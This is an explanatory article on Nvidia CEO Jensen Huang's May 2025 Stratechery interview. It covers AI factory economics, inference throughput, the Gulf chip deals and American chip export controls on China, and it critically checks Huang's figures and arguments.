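# Jensen Huang's Stratechery interview of May 2025: AI factories, computing demand and chip exports to China

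## The interviews and their background

Jensen Huang is a Taiwanese-born American engineer who co-founded the chip company Nvidia in 1993 and was its chief executive during all the interviews listed below. Nvidia began with graphics chips for computer games and now sells most of the chips that run AI. By March 2024 it was the world's third most valuable company (King, 2024).

Ben Thompson is a technology analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. He also publishes a weekly interview. On 19 May 2025 the guest was Huang, whom Thompson had met in Taipei that day, straight after Huang's keynote speech at the Computex trade fair. It was their fourth published conversation. The full list runs:

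- March 2022: Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, largely a history of how Nvidia turned graphics chips into general-purpose ones.
- September 2022: Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, on virtual worlds, a glut of unsold graphics cards and the first American limits on AI chip sales to China.
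- March 2023: Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI's iPhone Moment*, on what ChatGPT had done to demand.
- 19 May 2025: Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025).
- 17 March 2026: Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), recorded after the keynote that NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) dates to the day before.

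Huang gave no Stratechery interviews in 2024. In May 2025 Thompson counted three earlier talks with him, and in March 2026 he counted four, so anything quoted from a "2024 Stratechery interview" with Huang comes from somewhere else. The gap is awkward because it covers the 26 months in which AI came to dominate Nvidia's business. Huang did give two long keynotes in 2024, one in March at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, and one in June at Computex. They show the vocabulary he was using a year before he met Thompson in Taipei.

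### Chips, tokens and customers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does a great many simple calculations at once. Games created the need for it, since a computer has to work out the color of every pixel many times a second. An ordinary processor, or CPU, follows a few streams of instructions very quickly. Huang told Thompson in the March 2022 Stratechery interview that a GPU can have 10,000 streams in progress. Neural networks also turned out to suit GPUs, because they mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, which is work that divides easily into small pieces.

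CUDA is the software platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for things other than graphics. Nvidia launched it in 2006, gives it away, and earns its money on the chips it runs on. Every new generation of chips runs programs written for the earlier ones. Huang says it took almost twenty years to overcome a chicken-and-egg problem, in which developers would write only for a platform with many users, but users would come only if it already had programs. By June 2024 he counted five million CUDA developers. Customers stay with Nvidia as much for this accumulated software as for the speed of its chips. The software also matters for the China dispute, because a country that cannot buy the chips has a strong reason to build a rival platform.

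A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Huang overstated the number of tokens in a word when he told both of his 2024 audiences that it was about three; the usual rule of thumb for English is four tokens to three words. Tokens can also represent parts of an image, a protein or the movement of a robot arm, so Huang talks about them as a commodity that every industry might buy.

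To train a model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Huang worked through an example at GTC in 2024, according to Ernest Chiang's near-verbatim notes. Training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 950 years, so developers spread the job over thousands of chips. Huang said the job would take 90 days and draw 15 megawatts with 8,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation.

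Inference is the use of a trained model. When someone asks a question, a data center computes the answer token by token. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time anyone uses the model. Huang told Thompson in March 2023 that ChatGPT had sharply increased demand for both training and inference. A year later, he guessed that inference took up about half of the working time of Nvidia's GPUs in the cloud.

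Nvidia's biggest customers are the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use some of the chips they buy and rent out the rest. Their engineers can build a data center around whichever parts they choose, and several of these companies also compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips. Ordinary companies, or "enterprises", mostly rent from those clouds or buy finished servers from makers like Dell. In the March 2023 Stratechery interview, Huang estimated that 80% of the world should just use a cloud provider. By May 2025 he was addressing the two groups in separate speeches. Thompson suggested that the GTC keynote that spring had been for hyperscalers and the Computex keynote for enterprises. Huang agreed, adding that the Computex keynote also covered robots for manufacturers.

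### "AI factory" and "sovereign AI" in 2024

Huang was using the phrase "AI factory" by March 2022, with a somewhat different meaning. In his GTC keynote that month, which Stratechery quoted at length, he described companies refining their data and turning it into AI software, which made them "intelligence manufacturers". The factory's product changed from this software, the trained model, to tokens by 2024, as the focus shifted from training towards inference.

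The GTC keynote of 18 March 2024 drew more than 12,000 people to an arena in San Jose, according to NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024). Huang used it to introduce Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper. He compared AI data centers with the first power stations, where energy went in and an invisible, valuable thing came out, and said that their purpose was to generate revenue in the form of intelligence. He also described a trade-off that is central to much of the 2025 interview. The operator of a data center wants the whole building to produce as many tokens per second as possible, because that lowers the cost of each one, while each user wants their own tokens to arrive quickly. Huang's chart put one aim on each axis, with a curve for the best combinations that Nvidia's engineers could find by dividing the model among the chips in different ways. He argued that only programmable chips made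 that search possible, which is a reasonable technical point and also a sales argument against chips built for a single purpose.

Huang took the analogy further at Computex on 2 June, as Chiang recorded in *Think in Context*. He compared Nikola Tesla's generator, which made electrons, to Nvidia's, which makes tokens, a new commodity that he said would let a $3 trillion computer industry serve $100 trillion worth of other industries. Because a factory's income depends on its output, he said, operators would now measure everything, including uptime, idle time, utilization and throughput. The speech already contained most of the AI factory argument of May 2025, but the interview gave more prominence to the limit that a fixed supply of electricity places on output.

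Huang made his main case for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI computing and models, elsewhere. He discussed it with the United Arab Emirates' AI minister at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*, a post by Caulfield on Nvidia's own blog, reports him saying that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence because a national AI "codifies your culture". BusinessLIVE (2024) reported a blunter version: "You cannot allow that to be done by other people." The label seems to have been less settled than the idea, since Nvidia also published a reworded copy of the post that drops "sovereign" from the headline and uses "AI adapted for each country" in the text.

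The two keynotes mention sovereign AI only in a list of customers. At GTC, Huang listed "sovereign AIs" between regional clouds and telephone companies among the buyers of Blackwell, and at Computex he used the phrase "sovereign clouds". The press release that NVIDIA (2024) issued with the June speech describes "companies and countries" building AI factories together. So by the middle of 2024 governments were a class of buyer for Nvidia, and Huang had already pitched sovereign AI in person in the Gulf, fifteen months before the deals that he and Thompson discussed.

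The numbers in these speeches are rough, as Huang acknowledged when he called one calculation of savings "CEO math", which "is not accurate but it is correct". His estimates of the energy needed for training also differ. In March he said that 2,000 Blackwell chips could train the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days on 4 megawatts, or about 8.6 gigawatt-hours. In June he gave 3 gigawatt-hours for a model of nearly the same size. He may have used different assumptions, but he did not state them.

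### American chip controls up to January 2025

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licenses for exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia had received an order covering its best products, in the middle of a quarter and with no grace period. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading A100 and H100 that it slowed with physical fuses. They fitted the same sockets and ran the same software. A year later the administration blocked these chips by dropping the test for links and judging chips on total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, a Hopper chip with a fraction of the H100's computing power but very fast memory, so that it could lawfully sell a chip in China. In January 2025, days before leaving office,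 the administration extended controls to most of the world with the diffusion rule, which exempted close allies and capped sales to many other countries, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, a month after stopping sales of the H20.

Huang's view of the controls hardened over the same period. In the September 2022 Stratechery interview he said that it was excellent to know what the law was, and that the limits left Nvidia "plenty of envelope" to run its business. In March 2023 he described the fused chips as slower but compliant, and still the world's best. By May 2025 he was calling the diffusion rule "exactly wrong for America". The rules had become much stricter and Chinese AI much better, so he could have changed his mind for sincere reasons. But the change also fits Nvidia's interest closely, because Huang accepted the controls while his engineers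 could design around them and attacked them once they could not.

### Taipei, May 2025

Computex is the Taiwanese computer industry's annual gathering, attended by the companies that build what Nvidia designs. At the 2024 fair, Huang named ASUS, Gigabyte, Inventec, Pegatron, Wistron and others as makers of Blackwell systems. Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, was preparing new factories to meet the same demand. *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth 'Trillions of Dollars'* (Caulfield, 2025) reports that in 2025 he told more than 4,000 people at the Taipei Music Center that AI had become infrastructure, like electricity or the internet, and needed factories. He closed by announcing Nvidia Constellation, a new office for the company's growing Taiwanese staff, in a video that showed Nvidia's California headquarters taking off into space and landing in Taiwan.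 Thompson, who had a home in Taipei, opened the interview by remarking that the site was close to his house.

Nvidia's most important Taiwanese partner is TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes its advanced chips. Nvidia owns no chip plants, and each Blackwell processor joins two of the largest chips TSMC can produce. According to Barchart (2025), Huang opened the 2025 keynote by discussing Nvidia's strong relationships with TSMC, Foxconn and dozens of other local companies. He said that the work of Taiwanese firms had changed the world.

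Yet neither the interview he gave that day nor the one of March 2026 mentions TSMC by name, a real omission since both are about who will control AI hardware. In the 2026 interview, Thompson asks only in general terms about a shortage of manufacturing capacity. Huang had talked about TSMC in earlier interviews. In September 2022 he told Thompson that paying for a chip plant is easy but running one for customers is nearly impossible. He said TSMC adapts its process to each of some 3,000 client companies at once, including Nvidia. He also acknowledged that depending on TSMC had forced Nvidia to commit to orders long before it knew what it could sell, because the wait for chips had grown from four months to a year and a half during the pandemic shortage. In the March 2023 Stratechery interview, Thompson asked about TSMC's new plant in Arizona, whose chips would cost more. Huang treated the extra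 cost as the price of resilience, which every large company pays for in one form or another.

### The interview as a source

The May 2025 text is a lightly edited transcript of a friendly conversation. Huang had a stake in nearly every subject discussed, from how data centers should be designed to whether selling chips to China was wise. Nvidia was about to report earnings, and Thompson said at the start that he would not ask about them.

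On chip controls, Thompson told Huang, "For the record, I agree with you." He objected that Washington restricted chips while letting China buy the machines that make them, which he thought backwards because machines are easier to track. He later called the policy "un-American". Thompson mentioned the case for the controls only briefly, citing critics who feared that the Gulf deals would let chips reach China. Neither man mentioned military use of AI, the main reason Washington had given for the restrictions.

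The agreement also makes it easy to attribute Thompson's arguments to Huang when quoting the exchange. When Huang explains what Nvidia loses by leaving China, Thompson says that the real long-run threat is to CUDA and that China will build an alternative. Huang answers "That's right" and "Exactly". Thompson had raised the same worry in September 2022, that controls would push a whole market away from CUDA, but Huang did not take it up and talked about substitute products. In 2025 Huang does make a broader version of the argument in his own words, about developers and the size of a platform, so it would be unfair to say he borrowed it.

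Thompson pressed harder on technology and money. In 2023 he asked why Nvidia had written off future orders with TSMC just as demand for AI was supposedly exploding, and Huang's answer was vague. In 2025 he asked whether efficiency per watt matters as much in countries with plenty of power, which challenges a basic premise of the AI factory argument. Huang had to defend the point with arithmetic, using round numbers he made up as he spoke. He qualified several of his figures for China with "I think" or "what is it?", so those are better taken from Nvidia's accounts than from the transcript.

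## AI factories and the demand for inference

In May 2025 Huang's case for buying Nvidia's chips began with electricity. A data center has a power connection of a certain size, and as he put it in that month's Stratechery interview, "100 megawatts is 100 megawatts". A company that sells tokens from the building earns:

*revenue per second = power in watts × throughput per watt × price per token*

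An AI factory's power is largely fixed once the site is running, so its income depends on throughput per watt and the price of each token. Huang stressed throughput, where he thought Nvidia was strongest, but price matters just as much. Some tokens go to free chatbot users, and others might go to a customer who pays $10,000 a month.

By GTC in March 2026, Huang had a price list for tokens. In NVIDIA's transcript, it runs from a free tier through $3, $6 and $45 to $150 per million, with bigger models, longer inputs and faster answers at higher prices. He imagined a researcher using 50 million tokens a day at the $150 rate and said that for a research team the cost was "not even a thing". That usage would cost $7,500 a day per researcher, or nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days.

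### Throughput against speed

In 2024, Huang showed his audience the trade-off between total output and speed for each user. He gave figures for it in his March 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). He said one megawatt of Hopper chips could produce about 2.5 million tokens per second if users were willing to wait a very long time, but only about 100,000 if each user was to get 100 tokens per second.

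The loss comes from batching. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. Larger batches therefore lower the cost of each token but make each user's tokens arrive more slowly. Huang's curve shows the best combinations of cost and speed, which engineers call the Pareto frontier.

Huang advised operators to look for the point where total output multiplied by speed is largest. This is only a rule of thumb, because revenue depends on how much customers will pay for speed. When he calculated revenue at $10 per million tokens, he lost track of the zeros and got $25 million a second for the slow setting. The correct figure is $25 a second, or about $790 million a year. At the same price, the fast setting would earn $1 a second, or about $32 million a year, so it earns more only if customers pay more than 25 times as much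 per token.

### Prefill, decode and Dynamo

A model answers in two stages that place different demands on a chip. In the first, prefill, it processes the input, which might be a question, a long PDF or the memory of earlier chats. All the input tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them together and use each parameter it reads in thousands of calculations. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

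In decode the model writes its answer, and it cannot start on a token until it has finished the one before. At every step the chip reads the parameters again, together with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for everything processed so far. It does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Huang said that a model with a few trillion parameters has to move terabytes of data for each token. (That is too high for models like DeepSeek's R1, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.)

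Dynamo is open-source software that Nvidia released at GTC 2025 to run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. It sends the KV cache from one group to the other and resizes the groups as the work changes. Huang gave the example of a research agent that had read 94 websites for him, a task that is nearly all prefill, while millions of people chatting need mostly decode. The best settings varied widely along his curve. At the slow, productive end, Nvidia's engineers used batches of 3,000 and did not separate the stages. In the middle, they used batches of 64 and gave 26% of the GPUs to prefill. At the fast end, they used batches of two and gave 1% of the GPUs to prefill.

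Huang again concluded in favor of programmable chips, as he had in 2024, and Thompson took this as an argument against the hyperscalers' own chip designs. Huang said he had only been explaining how to build a data center, but added that a system good at only one end of the curve would be underused.

At the launch, Nvidia (2025) advertised a 30-fold gain in throughput on R1, which its technical introduction described as serving up to 30 times as many requests. For version 1.0 in 2026, Nvidia cited a smaller, better supported figure of up to seven times as many requests on Blackwell, from a benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That figure applies to one model at one speed, about 50 tokens per second for each user.

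### When free chips cost too much

Huang's best-known claim about AI factories is that a poor chip can be too expensive even if it is free. In the round-number example he gave Thompson, a one-gigawatt site costs $30 billion for land, building, power and operation, and the customer spends another $50 billion on computing, networking and storage, for a total of $80 billion. If a rival's chips have half the throughput per watt, the customer needs two gigawatts to produce as many tokens, and the site costs $60 billion. That leaves $20 billion of the same budget for equipment, or $10 billion per gigawatt, so the rival has to charge 80% less per gigawatt.

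If a rival's chips were half as efficient as Nvidia's, getting them free would still save the customer $20 billion. Huang did say that whether free chips lose depends on how poor the rival is, and the threshold can be calculated. If the site costs *S* per gigawatt, Nvidia's computing costs *C* per gigawatt, and the rival has a fraction *r* of Nvidia's throughput per watt, the customer needs 1/*r* gigawatts of the rival's chips to match one gigawatt of Nvidia's. The free chips cost more overall when *S*/*r* is greater than *S* + *C*, or when *r* is less than *S*/(*S* + *C*). With Huang's numbers, $30 billion for the site and $50 billion for the computing, the threshold is 30/80, or 37.5%.

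In the March 2026 Stratechery interview, Huang put the total cost at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and building. The table pairs the two low figures and the two high figures.

| Per gigawatt | May 2025 | March 2026, low | March 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | $30bn | $15bn | $17bn |
| Computing | $50bn | $35bn | $43bn |
| Discount a half-as-efficient rival must offer | 80% | 71% | 70% |
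| Efficiency below which free chips lose | 37.5% | 30% | 28% |

Shortly before that interview, Huang said on stage that an empty gigawatt site costs about $40 billion, amortized over 15 years. With that figure and the same spending on computing, the threshold would be around 50%. He did not explain the difference, but he may have been including finance or running costs.

The example assumes that the customer can get a second gigawatt at the same price as the first and sell its tokens for as much. It also assigns the full cost of the site to a single set of chips. A building outlasts several generations of chips, and spreading its cost over all of them would lower the threshold.

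A customer who cannot get a second gigawatt can spend $80 billion with Nvidia's chips and earn the full revenue, or spend $30 billion with free chips that are half as efficient and earn half. Nvidia's chips are more profitable if the full revenue exceeds $100 billion over the life of the chips. So a hard limit on power makes Huang's claim much stronger, as long as tokens sell well.

The market for old chips partly tests the claim about free chips. Huang said at GTC 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". A year later, he told the same conference that cloud prices for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, were rising and that spare GPUs were impossible to find. But Ampere chips are mostly in existing sites, and customers could not get enough new chips. The claim about free chips is about someone who is planning a new site and can buy any chips they like.

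### Where power is plentiful

Thompson asked whether performance per watt was mainly an American concern. He said the United States struggles to build power stations, while the Gulf states find it easier, and so does China, where abundant power can make up for "a lot of problems that Nvidia solves for you". Huang replied that a country may have more energy, but each data center still has a fixed size. This is less true of a data center that hasn't been built yet. Huang agreed that the importance of efficiency varies, and he used the cost example to answer the case of a customer who plans a double-sized site from the start.

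That answer is weaker when the site is cheap. If the site cost $15 billion and the computing still cost $50 billion, free chips would be worse value than Nvidia's only if they were less than 23% as efficient. Thompson finally argued that a customer with no other choice will make a weaker chip work, and Huang agreed.

Even in the United States, it was unclear whether power was the tightest limit. When Thompson suggested in March 2026 that chips had become scarcer, Huang said the limits were "probably close on everything". By October he expected land, power and construction to be the main bottleneck in 2027, according to Huxiu's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview on the investment podcast BG2. One host mentioned a market estimate of 50 gigawatts of announced chip demand, with sites for only 35 to 40. Huang thought the shortage would help Nvidia, since chief executives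 who had promised revenue would choose whichever chips produced the most tokens per watt. Huxiu's writer pointed out that it also limits how much anyone can build.

Huang also said in October that the value of Nvidia's products in each gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion to more than $40 billion, and he put a two-gigawatt project in Australia at roughly $80 billion. This increase helps Nvidia's revenue but weakens the argument about free chips, because the more a customer spends on computing relative to the site, the more they can save by accepting a less efficient chip.

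### How much computing reasoning needs

Even an efficient AI factory is worth building only if people want the tokens it produces. Huang told the GTC audience in March 2025 that "almost the entire world got it wrong" about demand, because reasoning and agents needed "easily 100 times more" computing than people had expected a year earlier. A reasoning model works step by step, tries several approaches and checks its results, so it might generate ten times as many tokens. It also has to generate them ten times faster to keep the user from losing patience, and Huang multiplied the two figures to get 100.

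Huang's calculation counts the same factor twice, since producing ten times the tokens in the same time is ten times the work. But generating tokens faster requires smaller batches, and on his Hopper curve the fast setting cut total output by a factor of 25. The number of chips needed could therefore grow much more than tenfold, possibly a hundredfold, though his calculation does not prove it.

Huang's demonstration was a seating plan for a wedding with feuding relatives. An older kind of model answered in 439 tokens and got it wrong. R1 got it right but used more than 8,000 tokens, about 20 times as many, on a problem that Nvidia chose. Training adds to the demand, because developers now have models make repeated attempts at problems with known answers. A million problems with a hundred attempts each, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, would require a trillion tokens.

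Two months later Thompson asked whether reasoning models would mostly work in the background, since people dislike waiting. Huang predicted that, depending on cost, reasoning models would become the baseline, because chips would be fast enough that users wouldn't notice the thinking time. He said Grace Blackwell, the system that links 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack, was 40 times faster than its predecessor, and the next step might bring another 40-fold increase. He thought agents could be 100,000 times faster within five years. Two 40-fold increases make 1,600, so reaching 100,000 would require another factor of about 60 from better models or further generations of chips.

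### Agents, company budgets and jobs

Huang said he would hire an AI agent for $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat", because it could assist someone he already paid $500,000. On those figures, the agent would pay for itself if it made that person 20% more productive. He expected other employers to pay as much for a robot.

Huang concluded from this that technology companies could sell into a much larger market than the IT budgets they had always relied on, which were worth about $1 trillion a year. Digital workers and robots would let them sell into companies' whole operating and capital spending, which he guessed was $50 trillion. At Computex a year earlier, he had put the two figures at $3 trillion and $100 trillion, so both are uncertain. The $50 trillion also covers everything that companies spend, so it is an upper limit on what AI suppliers could earn and little guide to what they will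 earn.

Huang expected the extra labor to raise world GDP over the next five to ten years. He said some jobs would disappear but many more people would find new ones, because employers were short of workers and American unemployment was at "all-time lows". The rate was about 4.2% that spring, which was low but above the 3.4% of early 2023. His argument works only while AI fills jobs that employers cannot fill with people. If agents become cheaper than the workers companies already have, GDP could still grow while those workers lose out. Huang did not discuss this possibility. In October 2026 he credited data center construction with about a million new jobs, but those jobs come from building AI factories and are little evidence of how agents will affect employment.

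### Demand in 2026

Token counts support Huang's view that use would grow fast. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that developers' traffic through the API for Google's models rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. At that pace, traffic would almost quadruple in a year.

That is still far less than Huang claimed at GTC 2026, where he said demand for computing had risen a million times in two years, or a thousandfold each year. He multiplied a 10,000-fold increase in the work per task by a 100-fold increase in use, and described the result as "the feeling that we all have". Token counts don't include the extra work that larger models do, but nothing Nvidia has reported comes near that rate. In October he gave the same million-fold figure for the growth in use over ten years.

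Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) added that the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. These were the first results since Huang's departure, which Nvidia had announced as a resignation as president, chief executive and board member.

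Sales on this scale show that customers believe in the AI factory, but not that revenue from tokens will cover its cost. In the October podcast, the investor Brad Gerstner estimated that the leading AI labs and similar companies would take in about $200 billion in 2026. He said they would need to double that in 2027 and again in 2028 to justify the industry's spending. Huang answered that such labs account for only 25% to 30% of demand for computing. He attributed about a third to startups and newer cloud companies, and another third to older uses such as physical simulation and fraud detection. He said those older uses would grow by 30% to 40% a year even without any AI labs.

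Huxiu's writer advised investors to wait until Nvidia publishes that breakdown in its accounts, since it is a seller's description of its own customers. If the breakdown is accurate, Nvidia depends less on the labs than its critics fear, and it also sells a good deal of equipment for work other than generating tokens, which Huang had called the "one job" of an AI factory.

Outside evidence supports Huang on efficiency. At GTC 2025 he relied on simulations in which Blackwell had 25 times Hopper's throughput for the same power on a standard test, and 40 times for a reasoning model. SemiAnalysis has since tested working systems. Huang said in March 2026 that its founder, Dylan Patel, had accused him of "sandbagging", or promising too little, because the gain was 50 times, not 35. But these comparisons are with Nvidia's own older chips. The claim about free chips depends on the gap between Nvidia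 and its current competitors, and Huang gave Thompson no figure for that in either interview.

### Groq and the fast end of the curve

In March 2026 Nvidia added a design from Groq to its AI factories. Groq was a startup whose chips generate tokens very quickly, and Nvidia had hired its team and licensed its technology around Christmas 2025. Thompson reminded Huang that a year earlier Huang had presented GPUs, managed by Dynamo, as covering the whole curve, and said he now seemed to be saying they did not quite cover it. Huang replied that Nvidia's GPUs still covered it better than any other system, and that Groq extended the curve at extremely high speeds, with some loss of throughput.

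He had been more direct on stage, saying that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks were hard to beat at around 400 tokens per second for each user but "run out of steam" at 1,000 for lack of memory bandwidth. Groq's chips avoid the problem by keeping the model in very fast memory on the chip itself. Each chip holds only 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for a Rubin, the GPU that follows Blackwell. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 Groq chips but only four Rubins.

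Nvidia's solution was to divide the work more finely. The Rubin GPUs do the prefill, hold the KV cache and handle attention, the part of decode that uses the preceding context. The Groq chips do the rest of decode, mostly multiplying by the model's parameters. Huang claimed that the combination raised throughput 35-fold in the most expensive tier.

He attributed the change to the rise of coding agents. He said all of Nvidia's engineers used them by then, and he would gladly pay for a service that made them ten times faster, because the engineers cost far more than the tokens. He told Thompson that work with Groq had begun about six months before the deal. OpenAI had meanwhile signed an agreement, announced in January, with Cerebras, another maker of very fast chips. Huang said he had not known about it and that it would have changed nothing.

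Huang suggested that companies with a lot of valuable coding work add Groq's chips to about a quarter of the data center. He did not recommend them to companies with mostly free users, which could use the money and power to serve more of those users. This was a change from May 2025, when he warned that using too many kinds of chip would make it hard to move work around. In October 2026 he still used a version of that warning against rivals' custom chips, telling the BG2 hosts that specialization makes chips less fungible.

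## The Gulf deals and the H20 ban in 2025

In the week before he met Thompson, Huang had joined President Trump in the Gulf to announce two AI projects. The Saudi project belongs to HUMAIN, a new AI company under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. NVIDIA (2025) announced on 13 May that HUMAIN planned to build up to 500 megawatts of AI factories with several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 of the newest Blackwell chips. Two days later the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with ten times as much planned power. According to the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the first gigawatt of a planned five was under way. The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help run it.

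Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported that HUMAIN later expanded its plan to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States. Abu Dhabi had its first batch of chips by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts to start up that year.

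### Energy into labor

Huang told Thompson that both countries had "an abundance of energy and a shortage of labor" and could now turn that energy into labor through AI agents and robots. If power limits an AI factory's output, as he argued, a country with plenty of power has an advantage.

But a country short of workers doesn't have to make its own tokens, because it can buy them over the internet. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) made a similar point in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that much of the commercial benefit of AI will come from products that companies build on cloud services located elsewhere. Huang's argument works better as a reason for the Gulf to export tokens. He expected HUMAIN to host foreign companies such as OpenAI, and the Commerce Department pointed out that nearly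 half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE.

The Saudi project fits Huang's idea of sovereign AI fairly well. The state owns the company, which intends to train "sovereign AI models" and already has an Arabic one. The Abu Dhabi campus fits less well, because its computing is only for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The UAE gets an industry but not the control over "the production of its own intelligence" that Huang recommended in Dubai in 2024. Nvidia still counted both as sovereign projects, so it seems to use the term based more on who is paying than on who is in control. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, Huang called sovereign AI "a new growth engine" and listed nine more countries that were building national AI factories.

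### Could the computing reach China?

Critics of the deals worried that Chinese organizations would get American computing power through the Gulf, by smuggling chips out or by renting time on chips that stayed there. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, said in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) that the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets" between Washington and Beijing. He also feared that subsidies would draw American data centers abroad, as they had drawn away the makers of flat screens and solar panels.

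G42 was a particular concern. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* mentions its alleged links to China's military and intelligence services. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted "verifiable guardrails", according to Fox News' *Trump reverses course on Middle East tech policy*. A bipartisan bill, the Chip Security Act, would have required chips to report their location, which would help against smuggling but not against remote use. Senate Democrats led by Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer called the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of controls, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*.

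When Thompson brought up the critics, Huang talked about his confidence in Trump and did not discuss safeguards. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered a more useful test, based on the size of the exports. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on course to build data centers as large as those the leading AI labs use. By their conversion rate, HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips equal at least 45,000 H100s, which is well within the safer range. The administration was reportedly considering more than a million chips for the UAE, which would fall outside that range.

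Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington's best means of enforcement was the threat to withhold future chips, since AI chips need replacing after three to five years. HUMAIN has pledged to divest from China, and G42 is testing a system that would let American officials see who is using its chips. Enforcement is less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to the American Security Project, a think tank. In July 2026 Washington nevertheless moved the UAE into a group of its most trusted export destinations.

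### Why Huang called the diffusion rule "exactly wrong"

The diffusion rule would have held back both Gulf projects. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), and companies had until 15 May to comply. It required a license for advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that it also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. On 13 May the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that it would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier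 status.

Nvidia could still have sold chips to the Gulf under the rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculated that a foreign company with strict security could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, and that trusted American companies could each have put up to 7% of their computing power in any one country. If HUMAIN had met the security standards, its first phase would have been well within the limit for foreign companies, but a million chips for G42 would have exceeded it.

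Huang objected that AI has several layers (chips, data centers, models and applications) and that the rule protected one at the expense of the rest. He also thought the timing was terrible, because Chinese competitors had just caught up. He said the goal should be to spread American technology everywhere "before it's too late". Thompson asked whether he meant competing models, and Huang answered by praising both DeepSeek and Huawei. The timing argument is much stronger for models than for chips, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, while Huawei could hardly supply chips to its own country in 2025. On the day Washington dropped the rule, it also supplemented competition with a warning to companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

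### The platform argument

Huang's broader case against chip controls treats AI hardware as a computing platform, like Windows or CUDA. It runs as follows:

1. The more Nvidia chips there are in use, the more developers write software for them.
2. More developers make the software better, and better software sells more chips, which takes the process back to the start.
3. If Nvidia is absent from China, Chinese developers write for Chinese chips, and the same process builds a rival platform.
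4. China exports that platform while other countries are still choosing their AI infrastructure, and America loses its lead outside China too.

Huang was not satisfied with the end of the diffusion rule. Thompson suggested that Washington was halfway to the right policy, because it had let Nvidia back into the Gulf but not into China. Huang replied that staying out of China was 90% of the problem.

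The first two steps describe how CUDA succeeded, and few of Huang's critics dispute them. The third depends on how many of the world's developers are in China. Huang told Thompson that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese", then that China is a market "where 50% of the developers are". On the earnings call he said half the world's AI researchers were "based there". He gave no source for any of these claims, and only the first includes Chinese researchers who work abroad. Huang pointed out that many of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those researchers will use American chips whatever happens in China.

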